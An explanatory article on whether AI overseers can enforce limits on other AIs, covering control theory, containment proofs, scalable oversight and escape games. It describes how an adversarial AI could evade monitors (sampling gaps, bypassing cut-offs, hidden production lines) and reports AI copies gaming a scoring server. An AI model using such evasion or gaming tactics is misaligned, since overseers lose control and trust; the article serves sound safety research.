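# Can an AI Overseer Enforce Limits on Other AIs in the Physical World?

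## What does it mean for one AI to enforce limits on others?

AI oversight of AI is the use of one AI system, the overseer, to keep other AI systems, the overseen systems, within set limits. Enforcement means making those limits hold even when an overseen system would otherwise break them, either by detecting and stopping breaches or by making them impossible. For example, a device that cuts a car's fuel at 120 kilometres an hour enforces a speed limit, whereas a limit printed in the car's manual relies on the driver to follow it.

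The sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, made an early case for the idea in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016), which called for "AI Guardians". They wanted guardians because AI systems keep learning after launch and can stray from their programmers' guidelines, because even the programmers may not understand how the systems work, and because the systems make many choices without human input. They argued that no human can monitor such changes in real time. They described several kinds of guardian. An interrogator would work out why a fleet of drones crashed, and an auditor would review the treatment advice that a hospital's software gives. A monitor in a self-driving car would make sure that the car does not learn to speed from the human drivers around it. An enforcer, which they expected to be rare, might suspend a military contractor's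 clearance after the contractor ignored repeated warnings about its cyber defences. In a companion article, *Keeping AI Legal*, they argued that human auditors, inspectors and police cannot hold AI-guided machines to the law without help from other AI.

The Etzionis wanted light control that would leave the overseen systems plenty of latitude. Other writers have proposed a much larger role for an overseer, up to Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", a single dominant system that would watch over the whole planet.

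The question is practical in 2026 because companies let AI agents work for hours with tools and network access. Agents are programs that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) lists sending email, moving money, editing files and calling outside services among the things they do. People cannot read fast enough to follow the agents as they work, and during the year developers disclosed that agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

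### Two sets of options

The set P contains every action that the laws of physics permit with the available energy, materials and machines. A smaller set within P, called H, contains the human-compatible options, which are the actions that humans can survive and would accept. An AI is unconstrained if it will use any action in P that serves its goal, regardless of the effect on humans.

An overseer then has two jobs. It must keep the actions of every other system inside H, and it must keep its own actions inside H, including those it takes to enforce the limit. An overseer that stops a dangerous factory by poisoning the valley around it does the first job but fails at the second. The overseen system, if it is unconstrained, has neither job and can search all of P for a move.

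How much this matters depends on how much of P lies outside H. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger (2020) argue that most of it does, or at least most of what would change the planet. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, a narrow band of temperature and air pressure, low radiation, few poisons and a supply of complex food, while machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. Critch and Krueger conclude that humans could not survive most potential future states of the Earth, and that an AI able to transform the Earth unstoppably would probably bring about one of those states unless someone tried to make it safe.

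This is an argument about the number of possible states. It doesn't give the probability that a particular AI would pick a bad one, and Critch and Krueger leave open how much safety work would be enough. Human survival depends on many separate conditions, and losing any one of them can be fatal, so the overseer has to protect them all. Changes that look harmless at first can also compound, as waste heat might if one factory became a million, so nobody can write H down as a fixed list of approved acts.

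Survival is also only the outer boundary of H. People could survive under an overseer that read every message and shut any workshop on suspicion, but many would refuse to live that way.

### Options and motives

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two ways of keeping an AI from seizing power its makers never meant it to have: motivation control, which shapes what the AI wants to do, and option control, which limits what it can do. He also counts making cooperation more attractive to the AI as option control. Societies use both methods on people, by teaching children that crime is wrong and by making it difficult and unrewarding. Carlsmith thinks writers on AI safety have focused too much on the extremes, either an AI that people could trust with any amount of power or restrictions that would hold no matter what the AI wanted.

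An overseer exercises option control over other systems. In a later essay on that subject, Carlsmith starts by observing that an AI's options depend on its capabilities and its environment, so one can intervene on either.

Limiting capabilities means measuring what a system can do, leaving dangerous skills out of its training, and perhaps removing knowledge it already has. But a developer cannot build a superintelligence that is poor at hacking or persuasion, because a superintelligence is by definition far better than humans at every cognitive task.

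Hardening the environment means arranging the world so that harmful plans fail. It can be local, in the laboratory or plant where the AI runs, or broader, such as better cyber defences everywhere. Carlsmith also distinguishes oversight, which detects bad behaviour and responds to it, from static barriers. He compares oversight to a prison's guards and static barriers to its bars.

Both guards and bars can fail against what Carlsmith calls superhuman strategies, which are plans that humans could not have thought of beforehand or could not recognise as dangerous while they were under way. Even a defender as skilled as the attacker may not be able to block every plan in advance. Carlsmith imagines a robber protecting a painting from an equally skilled robber. The defender may see that there are countless ways to steal it, too many for anyone to block, and that most would look innocent until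 it was too late. A guard has a somewhat easier task than a builder of bars, since the guard only has to recognise the plan that the thief actually tries.

Carlsmith warns that hardening an environment against superhuman agents will probably take superhuman labour, unless defence has a large natural advantage over attack, and that this labour has to be safe to use. People might get it by working upwards from weaker AI systems that they have good reason to trust. If they use systems whose motives they don't trust, those systems may approve bad actions or deliberately leave holes in the defences. Carlsmith calls relying on such help "extremely dicey".

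Option control over the overseen systems depends on motivation control over the overseer. Carlsmith recommends using option control mainly on earlier and weaker systems, and developing a mature science of motivation control before building superintelligence. He adds that even partial success at option control has some value later, because an AI has less reason to try a plan when it sees a smaller chance of getting away with it.

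The Etzionis treated this difficulty as the old question of who will guard the guardians. They answered that humans should keep the final say over both the overseers and the systems they oversee, with an off switch on each. This is hard to reconcile with their own premise that no human can follow these systems in real time, because a person still has to know when to use the switch.

### Five steps, and a factory

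Enforcement by an overseer breaks down into five steps:

1. Specify the limit, so that it is clear which actions fall outside it.
2. Observe what the overseen system is doing.
3. Recognise that a breach is under way or about to begin.
4. Decide on a response.
5. Intervene before the harm is done.

Software designs for business use already follow much of this pattern. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that records each event and checks the record against a set of safety properties. If a property fails, the monitor pauses the agent, reverses its action or calls for help.

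Suppose an AI runs an automated factory that makes water pumps. The owners have approved one production line, and an overseer must keep the factory to what they approved. The AI begins to build a second line in an empty hall without reporting it to anyone.

The owners' rule might be "install no production equipment without approval." It is debatable whether a repair jig counts, and a robot arm that the AI moves from the old line into the empty hall is approved equipment in a new place. If the wording misses these cases, the AI can still build the second line even when the overseer carries out every later step without error. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) compares this difficulty with that of contracts and statutes, whose drafters also cannot foresee every contingency, and looks to legal standards, which people can extend to new situations. The standard "expand the plant only as a reasonable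 owner would expect" covers the robot arm, but something then has to judge what is reasonable, which moves much of the difficulty to the recognition step.

Whether a rule can be enforced also depends on its form. The computer scientist Fred Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a mechanism that only watches a system's steps and halts it before a violation, without knowing what the system will do later, can enforce only rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". "Never power up an unapproved machine" has this form. "Dismantle unapproved machines eventually" doesn't, because the factory could always still comply later, but adding a thirty-day deadline would give it the right form.

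An overseer that observes the factory AI only through its work orders will miss an undeclared second line, because there will be no order for it. *Kairos* (2026), a design for confining software agents, describes the same problem with monitors placed where an agent calls its tools, which detect only the actions the agent declares. It puts the monitor at the boundary of the agent's machine instead, where everything going in or out has to pass. For a factory, that would mean electricity meters, cameras and a check on every lorry. Even then, as *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) says of software, the absence of any path around the monitor is an assumption about how people have set up the system. The monitor's design cannot guarantee it, and the overseer could miss whatever passes through a factory door that has no camera.

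Checking only a sample of actions makes this worse, at least for plans that need few bad actions. Carlsmith gives the case of an AI that needs five bad actions to escape from an overseer that checks one action in a thousand. The chance that all five go unchecked is 0.999<sup>5</sup>, about 99.5 per cent. For a plan that needs a thousand bad actions, the chance is about 37 per cent. The overseer is therefore more likely to catch an AI building a production line, which takes a great many actions, than one sending the drawings to another factory, which takes very few.

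The overseer may see a rise in power use, crates of electric motors and a robot arm missing from its place. Each has an ordinary explanation, so recognising the breach means putting them together. The overseer will sometimes miss violations and sometimes raise false alarms. Ray shows that for a fixed stream of proposed actions there is a best achievable trade-off between these errors, which no rule or combination of judges using the same information can beat. A stricter overseer of the pump factory catches more second lines but also blocks more repairs. Better information can improve the trade-off. Blocking also changes which actions are proposed next, so error rates measured without blocking may not hold once blocking begins. For example, a factory AI that cannot get its order for motors approved may order copper wire and magnets instead.

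The overseer now thinks a second line is more likely than not, and has to decide whether to halt the plant. In the monitor loop from *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, an inconclusive check raises a counter and the agent carries on, so here the hall would keep filling up. But halting the plant also does harm if a city's waterworks is waiting for the pumps. Carlsmith's extreme example is an AI fighting a war, where freezing it lets the enemy in. Engineers of safety-critical machines have a partial answer, which *From Intent to Execution Grant* describes as runtime assurance. Alongside the untrusted controller, they install a monitor and a simpler, well-tested controller that can take over. Someone has to build that second controller beforehand, and it has to be able to run the plant.

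An overseer may make the correct decision too late or have no means of carrying it out. It may be able to see an action without being able to stop it, a distinction that Basin and colleagues (2012) built into a refinement of Schneider's theory. For example, cutting the mains power does not stop a production line that has its own generator. Carlsmith describes an alert that reaches a human reviewer only the next morning, which may give the AI all the time it needs. Software designers can prevent such delays from mattering by holding an action back while the check runs, and *Kairos* goes further by letting the agent work on a copy of its files that nothing else can see. The overseer could similarly hold a delivery of motors at the factory gate, but it has no copy of the factory hall for the AI to work on, and it cannot recall products that have already left.

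A failure at any one of these points would let the second line run. If each step worked 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work about 77 per cent of the time. The figure is probably lower against an adversary, because a capable factory AI would look for the weakest step and plan around it.

The Etzionis argued that a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees, provided that the system cannot outwit or short-circuit it. Their example was a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. The comparison is fair, and the five steps show why breakers work. The limit is a number of amperes, and all the current in the circuit passes through the breaker. The breaker only has to react to a threshold, and its single response, opening the circuit, takes a fraction of a second. A household can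 usually tolerate losing power, and the wiring does not adapt to evade the breaker. The pump factory's overseer has a vague limit to enforce, sees only part of what is happening, and may face an AI that is trying to evade it. If the owners could route all power for new machinery through one switch that the factory AI had no way to bypass or replace, they could manage with a much less intelligent overseer.

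## Can harmful actions be specified and recognised in advance?

The pump factory's overseer has to recognise a forbidden act before the act does any damage. If it could do this for every possible act, most of its remaining work would be to block the forbidden ones. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no overseer can recognise every such act in advance, because no general method exists for determining whether a program will harm humans.

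### From halting to harm

Their proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program and input. A program can use a prediction about itself to make the prediction false. Suppose a predictor is always right. A programmer can then write a program that feeds its own code to the predictor and does the opposite of what is predicted, looping forever if the answer is "it will stop" and stopping if the answer is "it will run forever". Either answer is wrong, so the predictor cannot always be right.

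Alfonseca and colleagues start from an assumption that favours the overseer: people have already managed to write a perfectly reliable set of safety rules in code. The overseer then needs a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and its input, always finishes, and returns TRUE if running the program would harm humans and FALSE if it would not. A second procedure, Control, blocks the program if the answer is TRUE and otherwise lets it run. The proof that Harm cannot exist goes as follows:

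1. Take any program T and any input I. T only calculates and has no connection to the outside world.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and, once T has finished, carries out an act that harms humans.
3. T cannot hurt anyone by itself, so HaltHarm does harm if T halts on I, and only then.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer is TRUE exactly when T halts on I.
5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible.

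A control script in the pump factory might search the even numbers above two for one that is not the sum of two primes, and open a chlorine valve if it finds one. Christian Goldbach's 1742 conjecture implies that no such number exists, but mathematicians have tried for centuries to prove it without success. To know for certain whether the script would ever open the valve, an overseer would have to settle the conjecture.

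Redefining harm would not help. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem covers only behaviour, so a checker can still tell whether a program's text is longer than a thousand lines. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of questions the theorem covers, including whether an agent ever takes an action outside its allowed safe set. That is very close to asking whether an overseen system will ever leave H, the set of human-compatible options.

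### Every program, or this one

The proof rules out a single procedure that always finishes and is always right about every program. Any procedure must fail on infinitely many cases, as *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) explains for halting, but it may answer correctly on others. Even Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that powerful AI is uncontainable, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof applies only to arbitrary programs.

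*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, mainly argues that people can predict how some programs will behave, even though no procedure can do so for every program. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, and engineers reason successfully about much more complicated programs every day. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, although no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

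Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection. They assume that a superintelligence can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think an AI restricted in this way could not help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. CSER answers that developers could build even a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

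CSER has the stronger argument when the developer is the one trying to make the system safe, but an overseer is often watching a system that somebody else built. CSER also points out that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. This is reassuring about ordinary software, but much less so about an unconstrained AI that has a reason to make the effort.

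Even very small programs can be hard to analyse. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before halting, among all programs of its size for a very simple kind of computer. When Alfonseca and colleagues published, the best candidate known with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had been able to prove whether about 40 other five-state programs halt. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024. Hard work can therefore settle particular cases, but the checker has to grow more complex without limit as the programs get larger.

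Checking a shorter period makes the overseer's task easier. It may be impossible to know whether the factory script will ever open the valve, but the overseer can find out whether it will do so in its first million steps by running a sealed copy for that many steps with the same inputs. The overseer could then approve the script to run for an hour at a time.

In the proof, harm is an explicit instruction in the program, but an overseer in a factory might see that a script will open a valve and still not know that the pipe behind it leads to a school. CSER grants that an AI's consequences may be very hard to predict in practice even when they are computable in principle. For an overseer of physical machinery, this is probably a more serious problem than incomputability, since it arises with ordinary programs.

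### Refusing whatever the overseer cannot clear

Iyad Rahwan, a co-author of the proof, says in Process Online's *Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable* that the containment algorithm would be unusable in practice because people would not know whether it was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain the harmful AI.

A time limit removes that uncertainty. The overseer can refuse any program it has not cleared as safe within ten seconds. If its checks are sound, it will never approve a harmful program, but it may refuse some safe ones.

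The same proof shows that an overseer that always answers in time and never approves a harmful program must refuse some safe ones. If it approved every safe program, it would be the impossible Harm procedure. It must also refuse infinitely many safe programs, because its designers could correct any finite number of mistakes with a list of exceptions. Many of the refused programs would be oddities that nobody wants to run, but the theorem doesn't rule out useful ones among them. Alfonseca and colleagues describe the extreme case, a secure but useless AI sealed in a metal enclosure that blocks all signals.

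The main difference between a list of forbidden actions and a list of permitted ones is that only the second stops an action nobody thought of when writing the list. The pump factory's owners might permit six machining programs, at stated speeds, on the approved line. The overseer would then only have to check each order against the list, without predicting anything. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, accepts a restriction to approved actions as an example of a target narrow enough to state explicitly.

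If a list of permitted actions includes "run a maintenance script", the AI can put any program it likes into the script, and the halting problem applies again. Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. Twenty actions make about ten trillion different ten-step sequences, and the owners will have examined almost none of them. Großmann cites work by Glukhov and colleagues in which individually safe answers from a language model revealed harmful information when put together.

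The list also stops the AI from helping when something unexpected happens. If the factory floods, the AI may need to use a machining robot to move sandbags, but the list won't permit this if nobody anticipated it. The owners can widen the list after each incident, but every addition gives a hostile system more actions it could misuse. Großmann reports that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian similarly concluded that fixed policies for software agents either admit attacks that manipulate the agent's context or block legitimate requests.

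### Systems that are certain to stop

Because of the undecidability result, Melo and colleagues want to build AI systems whose safety follows from their architecture, and they start with systems that are certain to halt. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations for each output, so it always finishes. If its input is L bits long, a checker could in principle determine whether the network always behaves acceptably by running it on all 2<sup>L</sup> possible inputs and inspecting every output. In practice there are too many inputs to check. An input of 300 bits, about as much as 40 letters of text, has around 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> possible values, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

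Melo and colleagues make a more practical suggestion, which is to check each output as it appears. A program called a judge examines the input and output, then approves or rejects the output. The system replaces any rejected output with a dummy that the judge accepts, so the final output always satisfies the judge, regardless of the network's objective. This requires extra computation and makes the system less accurate, because some of the dummies will replace useful answers. The guarantee also depends on how well the judge is defined, which Melo and colleagues say is the main practical difficulty. For a factory, that means writing a program that can tell a good machining order from a dangerous one, which is the same problem the overseer already faced.

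The guarantee can fail for agents, which call their model repeatedly in a loop. Each call may finish and satisfy the judge while the loop itself never ends. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee with a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps, or with a design that forces the system into one of a few final states. They suggest around 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to analyse each one carefully. They also consider giving the AI a goal in which the penalty for continuing grows until it outweighs any possible reward. Unlike a counter outside the AI's reach, this works only if the AI actually has that goal.

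Melo and colleagues state that halting makes it possible to answer whether a system is aligned with human wishes, but does not make it aligned. A halted AI also does not stop the processes it has started. For example, the factory's controller could shut down on schedule at midnight and leave behind a machine that keeps building other machines.

Once a system is certain to stop, the remaining obstacle is how long the check takes, and Großmann collects results about this. Checking even simple properties of networks built from a common type of artificial neuron is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. For one simplified kind of transformer, the design behind large language models, Bergsträßer and colleagues showed in 2026 that the problem belongs to a still harder class, where the memory a checker needs can grow exponentially with the size of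 the problem. Testing doesn't remove the difficulty, because Agarwal showed in the same year that finitely many observations cannot in general certify a system's behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs.

Großmann stresses that these are worst-case results. He claims that nobody should expect a general procedure that certifies AI systems for open-ended use. The results do not imply that every restricted system or every property is hard to verify, and he accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

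The worst case deserves more weight when an adversary picks the cases. A factory AI with no hostile intent will mostly produce plans that are no harder to check than the work requires. A hostile one would benefit from looking for plans that are hard to check, and Großmann reports that Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. This result doesn't show that an AI could disguise a second production line equally well, because physical work leaves traces that a prompt doesn't.

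Alfonseca and colleagues allow that approximate checkers might reach an arbitrarily small error rate, though not zero. They conclude that there are mathematical limits on using one AI to guarantee that another poses no catastrophic risk at all. Many safety systems manage without such a guarantee, but Großmann objects that small rates add up. An overseer that wrongly clears one harmful request in a million, and faces ten million harmful requests a day from many copies of a system, lets ten through daily. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether one success is enough for the attacker. (The error rates of working monitors are a separate, empirical matter.)

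### Does an overseer need as many moves as the AI it oversees?

Recognising a harmful act is little use without a response that fits it. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication, derived a limit on this in the 1950s. He called it the law of requisite variety. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online reference work, gives it as

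V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V stands for variety, which one can measure as entropy in bits, so eight equally likely possibilities count as three bits. D is the set of disturbances, R is the regulator's set of responses, and E is the set of outcomes that remain after the regulator acts. K is the variety that the surroundings absorb without the regulator's help.

Suppose a dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and should stay at 0. A disturbance moves it to any of the eight with equal probability, so V(D) is three bits. The regulator sees where the dial is and can leave it alone or turn it back by four places, so V(R) is at most one bit. It can reduce the outcomes to 0, 1, 2 and 3 by turning the dial back when it is at 4 to 7 and leaving it alone otherwise. That is two bits, the minimum possible under the law when K is zero. The regulator would need eight different responses to return the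 dial to 0 every time.

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) apply the law to companies' AI agents. They take it to mean that a regulator succeeds only if the variety of its responses matches the variety of the disturbances. From this they derive a condition for certifying oversight, which is that the variety human supervisors can handle, multiplied by the gain from their tools, must at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour.

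The inequality does not support that as a general rule. Principia Cybernetica Web says that the matching version ignores K and "does not hold in general". Its counterexample is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using two actions, raising or lowering its rate of random movement. The dial is another counterexample if any number below 4 is acceptable. Four positions then count as one outcome, K is two bits, and the regulator's single bit of variety is enough to produce an acceptable result every time.

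An overseer doesn't need a separate response to each of a thousand forbidden machining orders if refusing deals with all of them. The Etzionis' circuit breaker also needs only one response. An overseer needs fewer responses when the same response leads to the same safe outcome for many of the AI's possible actions.

An unconstrained AI can choose its actions so that few of them do. For example, if a production line has its own generator, an overseer that relies on cutting the mains needs another response. A value of K estimated from ordinary accidents is therefore likely to be too high against an adversary. A large repertoire is not sufficient either, because the law only sets a minimum for the variety that remains, and a regulator can have hundreds of responses without having the right one. Responses that it picks at random, without seeing the disturbance, do not count towards the reduction.

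### Limits with gaps in them

A limit can be worth having even if it has loopholes. In arguments about dangerous AI, one person often proposes a rule, the other finds a way round it, and they repeat this until they agree that rules are useless. That conclusion follows only if the chance of a takeover stays high however many rules people add. The chance could fall instead, if each new loophole is much harder to use than the one before.

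Suppose an AI needs capability X to take over when nothing limits it, and a higher capability Y when certain limits apply. The limits protect people from every AI whose capability is between X and Y. If Y is high enough, the first dangerous systems will probably fall below it, since more capable systems are harder to build. Limits can provide this protection without a perfect detector of harm, so the halting proof is not an objection to them.

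In the pump factory, the owners might tell the AI to make at most 10,000 pumps within a year, on a fixed budget and without causing anyone's death. With a cap on pumps, the AI gains much less from seizing other factories. The deadline rules out plans that involve hiding for twenty years, and taking over a city is far harder if nobody may die. Each rule has loopholes, but a harmful plan would have to get around all the rules at once. Tight rules also make the AI less useful, especially for work that needs long planning. Looser rules may still help, because even a cap of a billion pumps removes the reason to turn the whole planet into pump factories.

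In this example the rules are part of the AI's goal. The AI gains nothing from a 10,001st pump, so it has no reason to break the cap. This approach, called motivation control, works only if training has given the AI that goal rather than a similar one with a loophole, such as a deadline that depends on a clock the AI can reset.

An overseer also has to deal with unconstrained AIs, whose goals contain no such rules. For them, a cap on pumps raises the capability a takeover requires only if something counts the pumps and can stop the line. Rules that rely on the same overseer are not separate obstacles, because an AI that disables the overseer escapes the cap, the deadline and the budget at once. However many rules the owners add, Y cannot exceed the capability needed to defeat the overseer and then take over without any limits.

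## Can a weaker AI judge a stronger one?

People will often have to build their overseer from a weaker model than the one it watches, because the system that most needs watching is usually the newest, and developers have had more time to test older systems and have better reasons to trust them. Scalable oversight is a family of methods that weaker judges, human or AI, use to supervise more capable systems.

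The methods rely on the idea that checking an answer may be easier than producing it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. Similarly, if the pump factory's AI proposes a new layout, an overseer that couldn't have designed it may still be able to check that no robot arm reaches into a walkway. But confirming that the layout has no dangerous fault anywhere may take as much skill as designing it.

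### How the methods work

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a strong model argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Suppose one debater claims that a factory layout is safe and the other claims that it isn't. The second has to name a fault, perhaps in the cooling system. The first replies, and the dispute narrows until it depends on something the judge can check, such as the flow through one pipe. The judge doesn't have to study the rest of the layout. Training rewards the winner, so the debaters should learn to be honest if true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

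*The Oversight Game* (2025) recounts that, in theory, debate lets a weak judge with limited time get correct answers to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. This requires both debaters to play perfectly. Real debaters don't, and a dishonest one may build an argument so tangled that its honest opponent cannot find the error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a protocol with worst-case guarantees for problems that are stable enough, which roughly means that small errors in the sub-answers do not overturn the conclusion. A chemical plant may lack that stability, since misjudging one valve can change the answer from "safe" to "unsafe".

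AI-assisted critique is a simpler method in which one model points out flaws in another's work and the judge decides whether they are real. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that in earlier studies critiques helped people find mistakes in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes made up problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise.

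Recursive decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains one version, iterated amplification, in which developers combine the answers to the easier questions and use the combined answers to train a model on the hard question. The trained model can then help with still harder questions. For the factory, separate assistants might check the floor loading, the ventilation and the wiring. They would miss a fault that arises only when the ventilation blows metal dust onto the wiring, unless somebody thought to ask about the two together.

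Weak-to-strong training uses a weak model to teach a strong one, in the hope that the strong model learns the task without copying the teacher's mistakes. Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered, where the gap is the difference between the teacher's score and the score the strong model could reach with perfect teaching. If those scores are 60 and 80 and the strong model reaches 75, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap.

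Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to improve this number, using a teacher of about half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student of about four billion. Two human researchers recovered 0.23 of the gap in a week. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 in five more days. Their best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but it produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model. The copies could submit each idea to a server that scored it, and some tried to game the scoring, so the researchers disqualified those entries. People overseeing a superhuman system would have no such server, because nobody would know the right answers.

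### A game between unequal players

These methods help a weak judge somewhat, but they don't show how much help it needs as the system it oversees improves. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by treating oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a usually more capable Houdini, which tries to escape it. They tested language models in both roles and recorded how often each Guard beat each Houdini.

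From these results they calculated Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is E<sub>G</sub> and Houdini's is E<sub>H</sub>, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>)

When the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. If the Guard is 400 points behind, the exponent is one and the chance is 1/11, or about 9 per cent. The chance is about 24 per cent if the Guard is 200 points behind and about 1 per cent if it is 800 behind.

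Each model got one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, and Engels and colleagues compared both with a measure of general ability. For this they used the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote between pairs of answers. They proposed that skill at any particular game depends on general ability in three stages:

- Below some level g<sub>1</sub>, the player cannot play properly, and a little more ability makes no difference. An average toddler never wins at chess.
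- Between g<sub>1</sub> and a higher level g<sub>2</sub>, skill at the game rises in a straight line. If the slope is 2, each extra point of general Elo adds two points at the game.
- Above g<sub>2</sub>, the player has mastered the game and more ability is no use. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw.

Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game in which players take turns adding one to four to a total, and the first to reach 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and the results roughly followed the three stages. They then tested four games that resemble oversight.

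In Mafia, five villagers act as the Guards and try to work out through discussion which player is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, the Guard is a judge who reads three rounds of argument between two models and tries to pick the right answer to a question. In Backdoor Code, one model tries to hide a harmful change in a working program, and the Guard inspects the program for it. In Wargames, a fictional company's AI tries to escape. The AI and its monitor each choose five actions a month for five months, and a third model narrates what happens and decides whether the AI got out.

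The success rates below are estimates for a 400-point gap in general Elo between the trusted Guard and the system it must ultimately oversee.

| Game | Guard's skill as general ability rises | Houdini's skill as general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises, faster than Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
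| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's result is arguably the weakest of the four when compared with chance, even though its figure is much higher than the others. A judge who tossed a coin would score 50 per cent in Debate, while a random player would almost never win the other games. An overseer that approved dangerous plans half the time would be close to useless.

The estimates differ because a 400-point gap in general ability does not produce a 400-point gap in every game. Where Houdini's line is flat, extra general ability does not improve its play. The low figure for Wargames therefore probably comes more from a story that favours the escaping AI than from the gap in general ability. Engels and colleagues conclude that people should look for forms of oversight in which the Guard starts with an advantage and gains more from intelligence than its opponent does.

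All four numbers are extrapolations, because the 14 models had general ratings from 1103 to 1377 and no pair was 400 points apart. They assume that the fitted lines continue unchanged beyond the data. That assumption matters a great deal in Backdoor Code, where even the strongest Houdinis barely won half their games against the weakest Guards. Stronger models there produced more working changes, but those changes were no harder to detect, and it's unclear whether that would hold for much more capable systems. The models also misbehaved only because the researchers told them to, and a system pursuing its own goal might try harder or plan further ahead.

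### A chain of overseers

A 400-point gap might be manageable if people crossed it in stages. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would become the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success.

Shorter steps are safer individually, but there are more of them. Suppose that Guards and Houdinis of equal general ability are evenly matched, and that each point of general ability is worth one point in both roles. Splitting a large step into smaller ones then lowers the overall chance of success. A single step of 400 points succeeds about 9.1 per cent of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24 per cent of the time each, so both succeed 5.8 per cent of the time. Four steps of 100 points succeed 36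 per cent of the time each, so all four succeed 1.7 per cent of the time.

The result changes if the Guard has an advantage over an equally able Houdini. Call the advantage A, in Elo points, and let the total gap be D, divided into n equal steps. The chance of success is then

p(n) = [1 + 10<sup>(D/n − A)/400</sup>]<sup>−n</sup>

With A at 400 and D at 1,200, a single step succeeds about 1 per cent of the time. Three steps of 400 each succeed half the time, so all three succeed 12.5 per cent of the time. Six steps of 200 are the best choice, and all six succeed about 19 per cent of the time. Chains can therefore help a lot when the game favours the overseer, but 19 per cent is still a poor chance of staying in control. The rates in the table already assume the best number of steps, so adding more would not improve them.

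For a chain of ten steps to hold 99 per cent of the time, each step must succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues also warn that real steps may depend on one another, which could make the errors grow or shrink. This dependence looks especially bad when an untrustworthy model passes its check, because it then judges its successor and the later steps offer no protection.

The same multiplication applies to repeated rounds of oversight. If each round carries a 10 per cent chance that control is permanently lost, the chance of still having control falls below one half after seven rounds.

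### What recent experiments found

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges were more accurate after the debaters had practised against copies of themselves.

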